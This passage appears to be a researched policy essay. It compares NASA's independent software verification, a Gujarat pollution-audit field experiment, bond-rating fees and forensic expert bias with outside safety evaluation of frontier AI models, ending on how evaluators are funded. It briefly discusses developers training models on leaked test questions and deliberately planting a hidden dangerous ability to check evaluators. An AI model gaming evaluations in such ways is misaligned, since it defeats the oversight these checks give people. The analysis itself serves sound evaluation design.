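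These checkers are separate from the teams that build each spacecraft, but they still work for NASA. The headquarters safety office is responsible for the program, and Goddard Space Flight Center, which also runs missions of its own, manages it. NASA wants its spacecraft to launch on time, which could make it reluctant to hear about software problems. But it loses the spacecraft if the software fails, so it has a strong reason to listen. AI safety evaluators often don't work for the people a failure would harm, because a dangerous model could hurt people who never bought or used it.

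### How an IV&V engagement works

NASA decides which projects need IV&V mainly by their cost and the consequences of failure. *SWE-141*, an entry in NASA's software engineering handbook, explains the current rules. IV&V is mandatory for crewed missions, projects costing more than $1 billion, and projects carrying significant radioactive material. Projects costing between $250 million and $1 billion, and some cheaper high-priority projects, also need it if their payloads are in the two most important risk classes. The head of a mission directorate, the part of NASA that runs a group of missions, can require it for other projects.

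The checkers then assess for themselves where the software is most likely to fail and how much damage a failure would do. They can't examine everything, since a development team may be many times larger than theirs. They negotiate a written plan with the project that lists what they will examine, how closely, and what they will leave out. A safety official reviews the plan and has to agree to it. The checkers can revise it if they find the risks are elsewhere.

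The checkers should start work while the project is still deciding what the software has to do. They read the requirements, the design, the source code, and the test plans and results. If a spacecraft must point its antenna at Earth after losing power, for example, the checkers would look for that requirement in the specification, trace it through the design to the code, and confirm that the project had tested it both under normal conditions and with something else broken. If a requirement relates to a hazard, NASA's standard requires them to run their own tests as well.

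AI evaluators rarely see this much. They often receive a finished or nearly finished model a few weeks before release, when a serious finding is hardest to act on. A language model also has no detailed specification of everything it should do, so even an evaluator with full access couldn't trace each behavior to a requirement and a few lines of code.

When NASA's checkers find a problem, they file a report. *A Case Study of IV&V Cost Effectiveness* (Neal, McCaugherty and colleagues, 1997) describes how this worked on DoLILU, a Shuttle project that updated flight settings on launch day. Each report explained the problem, recommended a correction, and described what could happen if nobody acted. The organization responsible had to give a formal response, which a working group that included NASA, the developer and the checkers then reviewed. Reports about safety stayed open until the checkers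 agreed that the correction was adequate.

The standard reproduced in *8.06*, another NASA handbook entry, says that checkers should give their findings to the developers and the program's managers without needing the developers' approval. OpenAI's outside assessors do need the company's approval to publish, although NASA's rule is about telling managers, not the public.

Managers can overrule the checkers. On the Shuttle, a control board made the final decision on software changes, and the checkers took part in its discussions. Today the checkers give managers an evaluation at each major review to help them decide whether to proceed. The standard requires the checkers to ensure that the project addresses the defects they find, but its IV&V requirements give them no power to stop a launch. NASA recommends that the plan state in advance how disagreements will reach more senior people.

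### Where the separation breaks down

The Shuttle's software checkers were less independent than the term "independent verification and validation" (IV&V) implies. A National Research Council committee used "classical IV&V" to mean that the checkers report to a part of the customer's organization that has no direct role in development. The US Navy did this for its Trident submarines, with one naval laboratory writing software and another checking it. Intermetrics, which checked the Shuttle software, reported to NASA at the same level as the developers. The committee called this "modified" IV&V because the same managers directed and paid both groups.

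That arrangement threatened financial independence. In 1992 the office responsible for the Shuttle wanted to end the contract, and it might have succeeded if the Council had agreed. NASA now pays for IV&V from a central budget through its Mission Support Directorate, so a project manager who dislikes a finding can't simply cut off the money.

But the central budget doesn't always cover every project that qualifies. Under NASA's current rules, the projects left out have to pay for IV&V themselves or get a waiver. A project that pays is funding the people who check it, and one that gets a waiver may have no independent check.

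Managerial independence depends partly on who selects the projects to be checked. NASA used to let its chief of safety add projects to the list of those that must be checked. The latest version of the rules, in force since March 2022, gives that choice to the heads of the mission directorates, whose own missions are being checked. Most large projects qualify automatically, so the change mainly affects smaller or unusual ones. The checkers assess the risks themselves, but then have to negotiate their plan with the project team.

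The most serious problem arises when NASA lets a development contractor hire its own IV&V firm. The contractor is then the firm's client and may refuse to let NASA's staff speak to the firm directly. If the contracts don't clearly require the two companies to share findings, NASA warns that it can be "locked out of important insight". NASA created IV&V surveillance teams to monitor the relationship between the two companies. These teams read plans, attend meetings and ask why problems remain unresolved. They can still be excluded from the meetings where the companies argue, which are among the most informative.

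Many outside evaluators of AI models depend on the developer in a similar way. But NASA has a contract with its software developer and can demand better terms in the next one, while members of the public who want to know what an AI evaluator found have no contract with the AI developer.

Technical independence is easier to arrange but can weaken over time. Intermetrics had its own staff and built its own tools for analyzing Shuttle software. But it worked with the developers every day, and the National Research Council acknowledged that the checkers might give in to peer pressure or accept a group's mistaken solution. The council found no case of this, and it thought the close contact was useful because the developers said that talking to the checkers had helped them find or avoid other errors.

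### Evidence that it works

NASA wanted to know whether IV&V saved money as well as preventing accidents. Software engineers commonly assume that an error costs more to fix the later someone finds it. In a widely used estimate from the engineer Barry Boehm, an error that costs $1 to fix while the team is writing requirements would cost $20 during coding and $100 once the software is in use. If IV&V finds errors earlier, it could pay for itself.

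Neal and colleagues tested this on DoLILU. They identified 695 errors in 100 of the checkers' reports and recorded the stage at which the checkers had found each one. In the parts of the software with complete requirements and design documents, the checkers found 88% of the errors before coding began, compared with only 25% in the parts with incomplete documents. They concluded that IV&V had reduced the project's costs.

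The data don't support that conclusion. They show that checkers find errors earlier when they receive material to review earlier, which is useful but unsurprising. The study had no figures for what IV&V or the corrections cost, so it relied on estimates like Boehm's. It didn't rank the errors by severity. It also had no similar project without IV&V for comparison, and the developers might have caught many of the same errors a few weeks later. An Intermetrics employee co-wrote the study, which assessed that company's work, although the paper discloses this and most of its other limitations.

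Later studies of the return on investment have the same difficulty. *An approach to Return on Investment (ROI) for Independent Verification and Validation* (Hunt, 2012), a consultant's presentation, cites a 2008 NASA study that found returns of 1.5 to 12 times the cost. That study found no agreed way to calculate the return, and even the same method gave different answers for different projects. Hunt points out that most such analyses assume nobody would otherwise have found the errors until the software was in use.

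Hunt's calculation depends heavily on that assumption. He supposes that IV&V costs 30% as much as developing the software, so checking 1,000 lines of code costs as much as writing 300. If correcting an error in use costs as much as writing 100 lines, IV&V pays for itself by preventing three such errors per 1,000 lines, and Hunt assumes that developers normally deliver software with seven to ten. But if ordinary testing would have caught the errors before launch, at a tenth of the cost, IV&V would have to find 30 errors per 1,000 lines to break even, and it would lose money.

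To learn how many errors developers would have caught anyway, researchers have to compare similar projects with and without IV&V. At least two small comparisons exist, and their results conflict.

NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory used IV&V on two medium-sized software projects in flight dynamics (how spacecraft move). It compared their productivity, reliability and ease of maintenance with those of two similar earlier projects that had not used IV&V. According to *A practical experience with independent verification and validation*, IV&V neither helped the development process nor improved the software. Page's presentation of the laboratory's work, *Methodology Evaluation*, limits the subject to "one class of application", so the result may not apply to software that controls a crewed spacecraft.

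The other comparison was an experiment at Virginia Tech. NASA's Langley Research Center funded it to test the claims made for IV&V, according to *Adding Value to the Software Development Process*. Two groups built software from the same requirements, and only one had an IV&V team. *Reducing the Mean Time to Remove Faults Through Early Fault Detection* (1996) reports that the group with IV&V detected faults earlier.

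Neither comparison is large enough to be conclusive. The Virginia Tech comparison had one group on each side, so a single excellent programmer could have decided the outcome. The laboratory compared new projects with old ones, so other things may have changed in between. Neither was designed to measure whether IV&V lowers the chance of a rare disaster, which is the main benefit NASA hopes to get from it.

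### The claim of an 83 to 1 return

In 2006 NASA's IV&V facility reported that it had saved the agency $1.6 billion in a single year while spending $19 million. That would be a return of 83 to 1, and the saving would have equaled almost a tenth of NASA's budget. *Rocket science and big money*, a critical essay published online, reconstructs the calculation.

The facility assumed that an error in the requirements costs 200 times as much to fix in flight as it does at the start. It counted 490 serious issues that its checkers had found at the requirements stage on Shuttle missions and 304 on science missions. It multiplied these by 200, then added smaller amounts for issues found at later stages, which brought the total to 186,505. Finally, it divided by the number of issues and multiplied by its spending:

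*(490 + 304) × 200 = 158,800*

*186,505 ÷ 2,239 issues ≈ 83*

*83 × $19 million ≈ $1.6 billion*

The 83 is therefore an average of how many times more expensive the repairs would have been if left until flight. To calculate a saving from that, NASA needed the cost of the early repairs, but it used the cost of IV&V instead. IV&V staff find problems, and the developers fix them out of a different budget.

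If the early repairs had cost $1 million, the same repairs in flight would have cost $83 million. IV&V would then have saved $82 million for its $19 million, a good return but far below 83 to 1. If the early repairs had cost only $100,000, the saving would have been about $8 million, and IV&V would have cost more than it saved. NASA's figures don't show which case is closer to the truth.

The calculation also assumes that the developers would have missed every issue until flight. The essay estimates that if they had caught each issue at the next stage, the ratio would fall from 83 to less than 3. It also disputes the rule that late repairs cost 200 times as much. The $19 million covered only staff, not the building.

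None of this shows that IV&V is a waste of money, because the calculation counted only the cost of repairs and left out the possibility of losing a spacecraft, which is the main reason to have IV&V. The National Research Council had made that argument in 1992. A replacement shuttle had cost about $2 billion and IV&V cost $3.2 million a year, so IV&V would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of losing a shuttle by about one in 600 each year, even without counting the lives of the crew.

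The Council thought the cost was clearly justified, but it said that nobody could accurately measure the risk of a software accident, so nobody knows whether IV&V reduced that risk by one in 600. The 12 potentially catastrophic errors make a reduction that large plausible. People who want to justify outside testing of AI models will probably have to rely on similar reasoning, since the worst outcomes are also rare or have never happened.

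### What it costs and which projects miss out

NASA spent $37.5 million on IV&V in the 2013 fiscal year, of which $25.2 million paid for checking software. The other third went to facilities and program operations, and the NASA Office of Inspector General thought some of that money was wasted.

The building in Fairmont was the main problem. Under the original grant, a nonprofit linked to West Virginia University would own it and pay for its upkeep. NASA agreed to pay for the upkeep instead, and over 20 years it spent $82.8 million running a building it did not own, which had cost $12 million to construct. This included $993,000 for a new roof, of which $145,000 went to a roofing consultant. In 2013 NASA paid $3.4 million to operate the building and about $556,000 to rent space next door for most of its Fairmont contractors. The auditors estimated that NASA could save up to $9.7 million over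 four years by changing these arrangements.

NASA couldn't afford to check all the software it wanted to. For 2014 it identified 17 projects that needed IV&V and funded it for 13. It would have funded only nine if Congress hadn't added $7.8 million to the president's request. Two of the projects that didn't get IV&V funding were satellites for measuring ice and soil moisture.

Congress's support may have protected the program as well as making it more expensive. Congress required NASA to spend at least $39.1 million on IV&V that year, so NASA's managers could not redirect that money. NASA still advertises the local benefits. Its *Economic Output, Education, and More*, a summary of the program's work in fiscal 2022, credits the program with $139.2 million in economic output in West Virginia. It also reports that the program identified and closed 26 high-priority risks affecting 15 projects,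 though this count doesn't show what would have happened without IV&V.

At the time of the audit, NASA expected to request $31 million a year through 2018. The portion for checking software would fall to $18 million by 2018 because facilities and operations would take a growing share. These plans are more than a decade old, so they are a poor guide to what NASA spends now.

The auditors also criticized NASA for keeping poor records of the risks it accepted when projects went without IV&V. Their example was TDRS-K, a communications satellite that NASA had identified as a candidate for IV&V in 2009 but whose IV&V it could not fund. The project's managers arranged some extra checks by people who had not developed the software. The auditors accepted these checks as technically independent but not as managerially or financially independent.

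After launch, the flight software let gyroscope noise interfere with the satellite's operation. The satellite had trouble reaching its proper orbit, and controllers had to send up a software correction. The auditors said there was "no certainty" that IV&V would have found the fault, although the program had listed reaching orbit as a high-risk function and could have examined the gyroscope software. The project had not recorded the fault in its risk database, where other teams could have learned from it. The next satellite in the series, TDRS-L, was among the four projects without IV&V funding in 2014.

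NASA agreed to make projects document the risk of going without independent verification and validation (IV&V), but it had been slow to establish more basic controls. A 2003 audit by NASA's Inspector General, summarized in SpaceRef's *NASA OIG* (2003), found that the agency had never given its IV&V facility a complete list of its software projects. The facility's staff had been phoning around and searching NASA websites to find them, and had missed at least one likely candidate for IV&V, a $72 million laboratory for the International Space Station. NASA's contract for the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which builds many of its planetary spacecraft, also contained no IV&V requirements until October 2003.

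These gaps matter for AI because an independent evaluator can only test the models it knows about and can afford to test. A developer may fund excellent outside evaluations of some models and still release others without any. A public list of models that qualified for outside testing but didn't get it, with the reasons, would help outsiders notice these omissions.

### Mission failures

Failed missions, which people often cite as evidence for or against IV&V, are fair evidence only if we know whether anyone performed IV&V on the faulty software and whether the checkers looked at the part that failed. The evidence on NASA's best-known software failures is weaker than it first appears.

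NASA lost two Mars spacecraft in 1999, Mars Climate Orbiter and Mars Polar Lander. NASA's handbook attributes the loss of the orbiter to a unit conversion error that went undetected through design, development and testing, and says a rigorous independent verification and validation (IV&V) program "could have identified the issue early". This claim is reasonable because IV&V normally includes checking how different pieces of software exchange data. But it is a later judgment about what might have happened, in a document that explains why NASA requires IV&V, and it doesn't establish what checks the orbiter's software received.

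The handbook doesn't make the same argument about Mars Polar Lander, and we have no good reason to count that loss for or against IV&V without knowing who checked the lander's software. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory's contract didn't require IV&V, but a project could have chosen to have it anyway.

Boeing's Starliner, a spacecraft for carrying astronauts to the International Space Station, had two software errors on its first test flight, which flew without a crew in December 2019. Starliner set its clock from the launch rocket too early, so it acted as if it were at a different point in the mission and failed to perform the right maneuvers. Engineers then searched for other software problems and found one in the thruster commands for the return to Earth. A member of NASA's safety panel said it could have caused "catastrophic spacecraft failure" if left uncorrected, according to Aviation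 Week's *Starliner Gives Boeing A Hard Lesson In How Not To Verify Software*. Boeing corrected it before the capsule came down.

A joint NASA and Boeing team identified 61 actions to deal with the two errors, including more realistic testing of the software through all phases of flight. The full review eventually produced 80 recommendations, according to SpaceNews. NASA also examined its own role and, in a public update on the review, promised to "improve its software independent verification and validation performance".

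That promise implies that NASA was dissatisfied with its IV&V on Starliner. NASA did not say in the update whether the checkers examined the code for the clock or the thrusters, or whether they raised concerns that someone ignored. The update is therefore not enough to conclude that IV&V missed these errors or that they got through because nobody performed it.

NASA's other responses to the failure, which had exposed weak checking, included more audits of the flight software and a larger role in the board that approved changes to it. NASA also decided to place some of its own staff alongside Boeing's software team.

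## The Gujarat experiment on who chooses and pays the auditor

NASA rarely compared similar projects with and without outside checkers, so it never learned how much difference they made. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) made a similar comparison in the Indian state of Gujarat, where private auditors measure factory pollution. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, they randomly assigned about half of 473 industrial plants to a new system in which the plants no longer chose or paid their auditors. The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

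All the auditors worked for firms legally separate from the plants. The experiment therefore compared two ways of using outside auditors, and did not compare outside auditors with a plant's own staff.

### How plants bought their audits

In 1995 farmers sued the state of Gujarat over industrial waste in an irrigation canal, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, a nonprofit that helped fund the experiment. The state's High Court responded by requiring highly polluting plants to hire private auditors. An auditor visited the plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the air and wastewater, and sent a report to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

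The court had considered conflicts of interest. Auditors needed technical degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify anyone who filed an inaccurate report.

Judging by audit prices, these safeguards seem to have failed. Plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study. Auditors and plants told the economists that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees. At those prices, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements. The regulator didn't trust the reports and gave them only a cursory review.

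To find out how wrong the reports were, the economists hired engineering colleges to test for the same pollutants at the same points in each plant, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit. At plants in the old system, the colleges did this near the end of the second year, without warning the auditors.

### What a passing report was worth

Auditors in the old system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine solids that come out of a boiler's chimney. The colleges found that 59% did.

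The auditors' numbers also looked invented. They put 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the colleges found only 19% in that range. The colleges' readings would have clustered there too if plants had been cleaning their smoke just enough to comply. The colleges also found more very clean plants than the auditors did. Some clean plants received a figure just under the limit because an auditor who wasn't measuring anything had no reason to report an unusually good result.

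Suppose a regulator has 100 of these plants and knows from the colleges' work that 41 comply and 59 do not. The auditors fail 7 plants and pass 93. If all 7 failures are real violators, the 93 passes consist of the 41 plants that comply and 52 that don't:

*chance that a plant complies, given a pass = 41 ÷ (41 + 52) ≈ 44%*

Before opening the report, the regulator would have put the chance at 41%. A pass raises it by three percentage points.

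A passing report is informative only if plants that break the limit are less likely to get one. Here every compliant plant passed, but so did 52 of the 59 violators (88%), so the reader learns almost nothing from a pass. This calculation favors the auditors because it assumes they never failed a compliant plant. If all 7 failures had been mistakes, only 34 of the 93 passing plants would comply, and a plant that passed would be slightly less likely to comply than one chosen at random.

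These percentages come from about 74 plants, so they are not precise. Pollution also varies from day to day, so two honest people measuring a week apart could get different results. But this variation would have produced errors in both directions, and the auditors' errors overwhelmingly helped plants pass.

The auditor's legal separation from the plant did not prevent this. An auditor who failed a plant risked losing that client, and a reputation for leniency could attract others. Plants could also compare prices, and auditors could charge less if they skipped the measurements.

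### The new system

The economists put 233 of the 473 plants into the new system for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 in the old one. They changed four things:

- **Assignment.** They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- **Payment.** Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool. This covered the cost of the work and left a small profit.
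- **Spot checks.** The engineering colleges rechecked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would check.
- **Bonuses.** In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

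Auditors became much more honest under the new system. Across all the air and water pollutants, auditors in the old system reported readings within the limit 29 percentage points more often than the colleges did. In the new system, the gap was about 5 points, roughly 80% smaller.

| All pollutants | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to the colleges | 55.7% | 61.5% |
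| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Best-case chance that a passing reading was correct | 66% | 92% |

The last row uses the same generous assumption as the calculation for particulates, that every reported violation was real. In the old system, a pass raised the chance that a reading was within the limit from about 56% to at most 66%. In the new system, a pass raised it from about 62% to at most 92%.

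Nine of the 42 audit firms in the first year and 15 of the 34 in the second worked in both systems at once. These firms reported higher pollution at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them, so the improvement can't be due only to better firms joining the new system.

Some false reporting remained. For particulates, auditors in the new system still put 39% of plants in the band just under the limit, while the colleges put 14% there.

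Plants responded to the stricter audits by polluting less. About six months after the last audit, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the research network behind the study, gives this as a 28% reduction. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

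That average depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the old system. When the economists capped the most extreme readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They think the readings were genuine, because those plants had a history of violations.

The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The dirtiest plants made most of the pollution cuts, probably because they faced the greatest risk of punishment. The regulator threatened to close or cut off plants in fewer than 10% of cases when they were less than 50% over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases when they were over ten times the limit. An accurate report gave a plant a strong reason to change only if the regulator was likely to act on it.

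A parallel experiment supports that interpretation. The researchers increased state inspections at some plants from about two a year to about four. In preliminary results, Duflo and colleagues found that inspectors cited these plants for more violations, but pollution did not fall significantly. They suggested that an inspection was still several steps away from a penalty.

The economists estimated that the audit reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. They called these figures far from definitive because they had to guess at the harm each unit of pollution causes and counted only part of what plants spent to reduce pollution.

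### Which change mattered

The experiment can't show which of the four changes made auditors more honest, because every plant in the new system got all four. The sample was too small to test each one separately.

This limits what we can learn about independence from the experiment. Random assignment and central payment made the auditors more independent of the plants, while spot checks and bonuses made them more accountable to someone else. A regulator could use spot checks and bonuses even if the plants still chose and paid the auditors. Some, perhaps much, of the improvement may have come from auditors' fear of getting caught.

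The experiment gives some hints about the separate effects. When the bonuses began, reported pollution at plants in the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system and existing trends. Unless something else changed at the same time, the bonuses had an effect of their own. But auditors in the new system had already been reporting higher pollution since the first season, so the bonuses can't explain the whole difference.

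When the colleges finally rechecked some plants in the old system, auditors whose work had just been rechecked began reporting more accurately at other old-system plants, even though those plants still chose and paid them. The economists call this evidence tentative, but it suggests that checking can make auditors more honest even without independence.

They also argue that each change would be weaker alone. An auditor who gets a higher fee but faces no checks can keep the money and skip the measurements. Spot checks help less if plants still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency still brings in business. Random assignment won't produce good measurements if the fee is too low to cover them. These arguments are sensible, but the experiment did not test them.

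### What Gujarat adopted

The regulator's leaders approved the reform in 2012, but they also needed the High Court's permission, which took until 2015. Software now assigns auditors to plants at random, so neither plants nor officials can choose the auditor. According to J-PAL, plants still pay for the audits, but at a fixed price, so a plant can't shop for a cheaper auditor or offer a higher official fee for a favorable report.

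The state left out the on-site spot checks. 3ie reported that, as of 2019, officials were reviewing the audit reports instead of sending academics to repeat the measurements. A former official said that the regulator had adopted only the feasible suggestions and kept the rest for later. 3ie thought the reason might be a shortage of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors.

Officials can't tell from a plausible number on a form whether anyone took the measurement. An auditor and a plant can also make a private deal after the software matches them. Neither J-PAL nor 3ie gives figures for the audits' accuracy after 2015, so the experiment's 80% reduction in false reporting may not apply to the system Gujarat runs.

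Regulators in two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, held consultations on similar reforms but changed nothing. In 2025 India's national government issued audit rules that provide for random assignment of auditors, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a legal critique, argues that unclear authority and poor transparency could still undermine the auditors' credibility.

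### Bond ratings before and after issuers paid

The market for credit ratings looks more like AI evaluation, because a few agencies produce most of the ratings. A rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Investors once paid for these judgments, but in 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974.

*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. During the four years when only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A general improvement in the bonds can't explain this, because it should have raised Moody's ratings as well.

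Jiang and colleagues estimate that S&P's ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. This lowered the interest rate on a bond by roughly a tenth of a percentage point and saved the issuer about $51,000 a year. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds where it had more reason to please the issuer, either because the expected fee was larger or because the issuer had more to gain from a better rating.

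The effect was far smaller than the false reporting in Gujarat. Blatant inflation would have damaged S&P's reputation, because its ratings were public and investors could eventually see which bonds defaulted, but this risk didn't prevent the rise in ratings.

The higher ratings may also have been more accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) studies the same two switches and finds that agencies paid by issuers became relatively better at predicting defaults and predicted them earlier. It proposes that issuers share more private information with an agency they pay. If so, S&P's earlier ratings may have been too low because it knew less.

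Both explanations could be partly true. The first fits the finding that ratings rose only where S&P had more to gain, while the second fits the better predictions. Similarly, an AI developer may share more with an evaluator it hires, and that evaluator could be both better informed and more inclined to please the developer.

### Experts who thought they were on a side

Gujarat's auditors probably knew their reports were false. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, tested whether professionals who try to be fair also favor whoever hires them.

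Researchers offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training on two tests that courts use to judge how dangerous an offender is. In exchange, the experts agreed to return a few weeks later and score some case files for pay. Of the 118 who took the training, 108 came back. Each spent about 15 minutes with a lawyer, who told half of them he worked for the prosecution and the other half he worked for the defense. All the experts then scored the same files. Only four guessed that the case was fake, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*.

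Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution scored each of the three main offenders about three points higher, on average, on a checklist of psychopathic traits than defense experts did. The researchers then paired every prosecution expert with every defense expert, as if they were opposing each other in court. In 29% of the pairs, the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher. Scoring error alone should produce a gap that large in that direction less than 3% of the time. A score of 30 usually marks an offender as especially dangerous, so a six-point difference could change how a court sees someone.

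The gap was smaller on the second test, which leaves less room for judgment. Not every expert showed bias, and those who did seem not to have noticed it. "Nobody thinks they're the hired gun, right?" Murrie told Pacific Standard. When the researchers sent participants their results, public employees blamed private practitioners, and older and younger experts blamed each other.

The experts were paid $100 a file whatever score they gave, so an evaluator whose fee doesn't depend on the result, as OpenAI promises its assessors, could still be biased. Some experts may have hoped for more work from the same lawyer, but feeling part of a team may have been enough to bias them.

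Later results are less consistent. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, gave 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany a summary of a child abuse case and told them which party had retained them. Ratings of the child's credibility did not differ significantly between the two sides, but participants retained by the defense put more emphasis on evidence against the child's statement. Having participants compare competing explanations in a structured table did not significantly reduce this difference. Participants only read about the case online, which may influence them less than meeting a lawyer in person would.

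Experts can also choose their side before anyone hires them. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists about death penalty cases. Eighteen would work for the defense but not the prosecution, and none would do the reverse. The eighteen tended to oppose the death penalty strongly. A lottery can stop clients from choosing sympathetic experts, but experts still decide which work to volunteer for. People who choose to test AI models for catastrophic risks may also be more worried about those risks than most people, which could bias them in the opposite direction from being paid by the developer.

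### Applying the remedies to AI

Passing an AI safety evaluation is weak evidence of safety if nearly every model would pass, just as passing a pollution audit is weak evidence if nearly every plant would. Readers need to know how often the evaluator's tests would pass a dangerous model. Regulators in Gujarat could check an audit by measuring a plant's emissions again. AI evaluators have no equally simple check, and the small size of the field also makes the other remedies harder to copy.

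**Random assignment.** Eighteen audit firms took part in Gujarat's new system in the first year and 27 in the second, all certified for the same work. The AI Evaluator Forum has twelve members, and a group that is good at testing AI models for hacking ability may know little about biological weapons, so only two or three might be qualified for a given evaluation. Choosing among three evaluators by lottery would still stop a developer from always picking the most lenient one. But the developer would soon know all three, and each would expect to work with it again.

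A lottery would also waste some of what evaluators learn about a developer. A pollution auditor could do the job in three one-day visits, while an AI evaluator may spend weeks learning a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where learning about a client takes a lot of work, as in financial auditing. Longer assignments would suit AI better, though they would also give evaluators more time to grow close to the developer's staff.

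Paying evaluators centrally would make them less dependent on a few developers, and several proposals for AI would do this through a pooled fund. The fee in Gujarat also had to be high enough to pay for real measurements. Similarly, an AI evaluator that takes no money from developers will still understate what a model can do if it can't afford to let the model work for long.

Spot checks in Gujarat could rely on a legal limit and standard instruments. If an auditor reported 140 milligrams per cubic meter and the college found 400, something was probably wrong with the audit. AI evaluators have no comparable standard. If one team captures 30 of 50 flags with a model and a second team captures 42, the first may still have done everything it said it did, because the two teams may have used different prompts or time limits.

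A spot check could still show whether the evaluator did the work. A second team could rerun some of the tests with the same model, prompts and limits, or rescore a sample of the model's answers without seeing the first scores. This would catch invented or careless results, which were a large part of the problem in Gujarat, but not a weak test that was run honestly.

Paying AI evaluators bonuses for matching a second team's result would be riskier. The bonuses worked in Gujarat because both teams measured the same emissions. Two AI evaluators with this incentive might settle on the same standard tests, and one that found an unusual danger could lose money for disagreeing.

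A better check might be to plant a known problem. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which a supervisor secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. They didn't need to do this with pollution because they could measure it again. For AI, a government or another outside body could train a model to have a hidden dangerous ability and give it to several evaluators alongside ordinary models. Evaluators who missed the ability would have failed a test with a known answer. Finding it would be weaker evidence of reliability, because a planted ability may be easier to find than an unintended one.

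Researchers would also struggle to repeat the Gujarat experiment on AI companies. The economists had 473 plants and still couldn't separate the effects of their four changes. Only a handful of companies develop frontier AI, so even a well-designed trial of ways to choose and pay evaluators would produce very few comparisons.

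## Who tests frontier models, and what ties them to developers

Only a few outside organizations test frontier models, and developers do most of the testing themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models. Developers had done 68% of the evaluations. The same few outside evaluators appeared repeatedly, and some had taken money from developers whose models they helped evaluate.

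Developers differ widely in how much outside testing they disclose. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, compared eight of them in late 2025. It listed nine outside groups that had tested OpenAI's GPT-5 and two that had tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Google DeepMind paid its outside testers but did not name them, and its own staff rated how serious the problems were and wrote the reports. The institute found no mention of outside testing for the models from Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

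By late 2026, the best-known outside evaluators included the nonprofits METR, SecureBio and Transluce; the companies Apollo Research and Goodfire; and two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

### The nonprofits

METR studies whether developers could lose control of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on a computer. Of the seven, it has the strictest published funding rules. It relies mainly on donations, takes no funding from AI companies, and refuses gifts from employees of frontier developers. Its supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the AI Security Institute, and it has a small contract to advise the European Union's AI Office. In *Why donate?*, METR credits independent funding with letting it pursue the most promising research.

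METR accepts free use of developers' models, which it calls "significant free tokens", for evaluations, research and engineering. Free tokens for an evaluation are hard to object to, because someone has to pay to run the model and the developer can do so most cheaply. Free tokens for engineering are closer to a gift, since METR would otherwise have to buy them. A developer that withdrew them would in effect be cutting METR's budget. METR promises to disclose, in its reports on companies, any conflicts of interest it can't remove.

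SecureBio tests whether models could help someone cause a biological disaster. It asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and takes no money for other assessments. In each public report, it states whether the developer paid for that assessment, which is more useful to readers than a general policy. Payment never depends on the result, and SecureBio gives developers no financial or organizational control over its work.

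It also keeps some of its test questions entirely private. If a model does much better on the other questions, which its developer may have seen, the developer may have trained the model on them. That kind of interference can't be detected through rules about funding.

Transluce builds software for examining AI models and releases it for anyone to use. Its founders argued in their founding letter that AI companies can't be the main judges of their own safety, because their commercial interests conflict with it. According to its *Fund scalable democratic oversight of AI*, Transluce earns about 20% of its funding and wants to turn that income into a sustainable business. Donations would pay for work in the public interest that customers might not want. If developers become its main customers, Transluce will depend more on the companies whose judgment its founders distrusted.

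Assessors have a reasonable case for charging developers. FAR.AI, another nonprofit that tested GPT-5, explains in *We are committed to transparency* that it charges for-profit developers market rates where practical, so that its donors don't subsidize private companies. The Gujarat audits also showed that audits can suffer when nobody pays enough for proper work. But many assessors are small, as Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* points out, so they can easily become dependent on the companies they assess.

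### The companies

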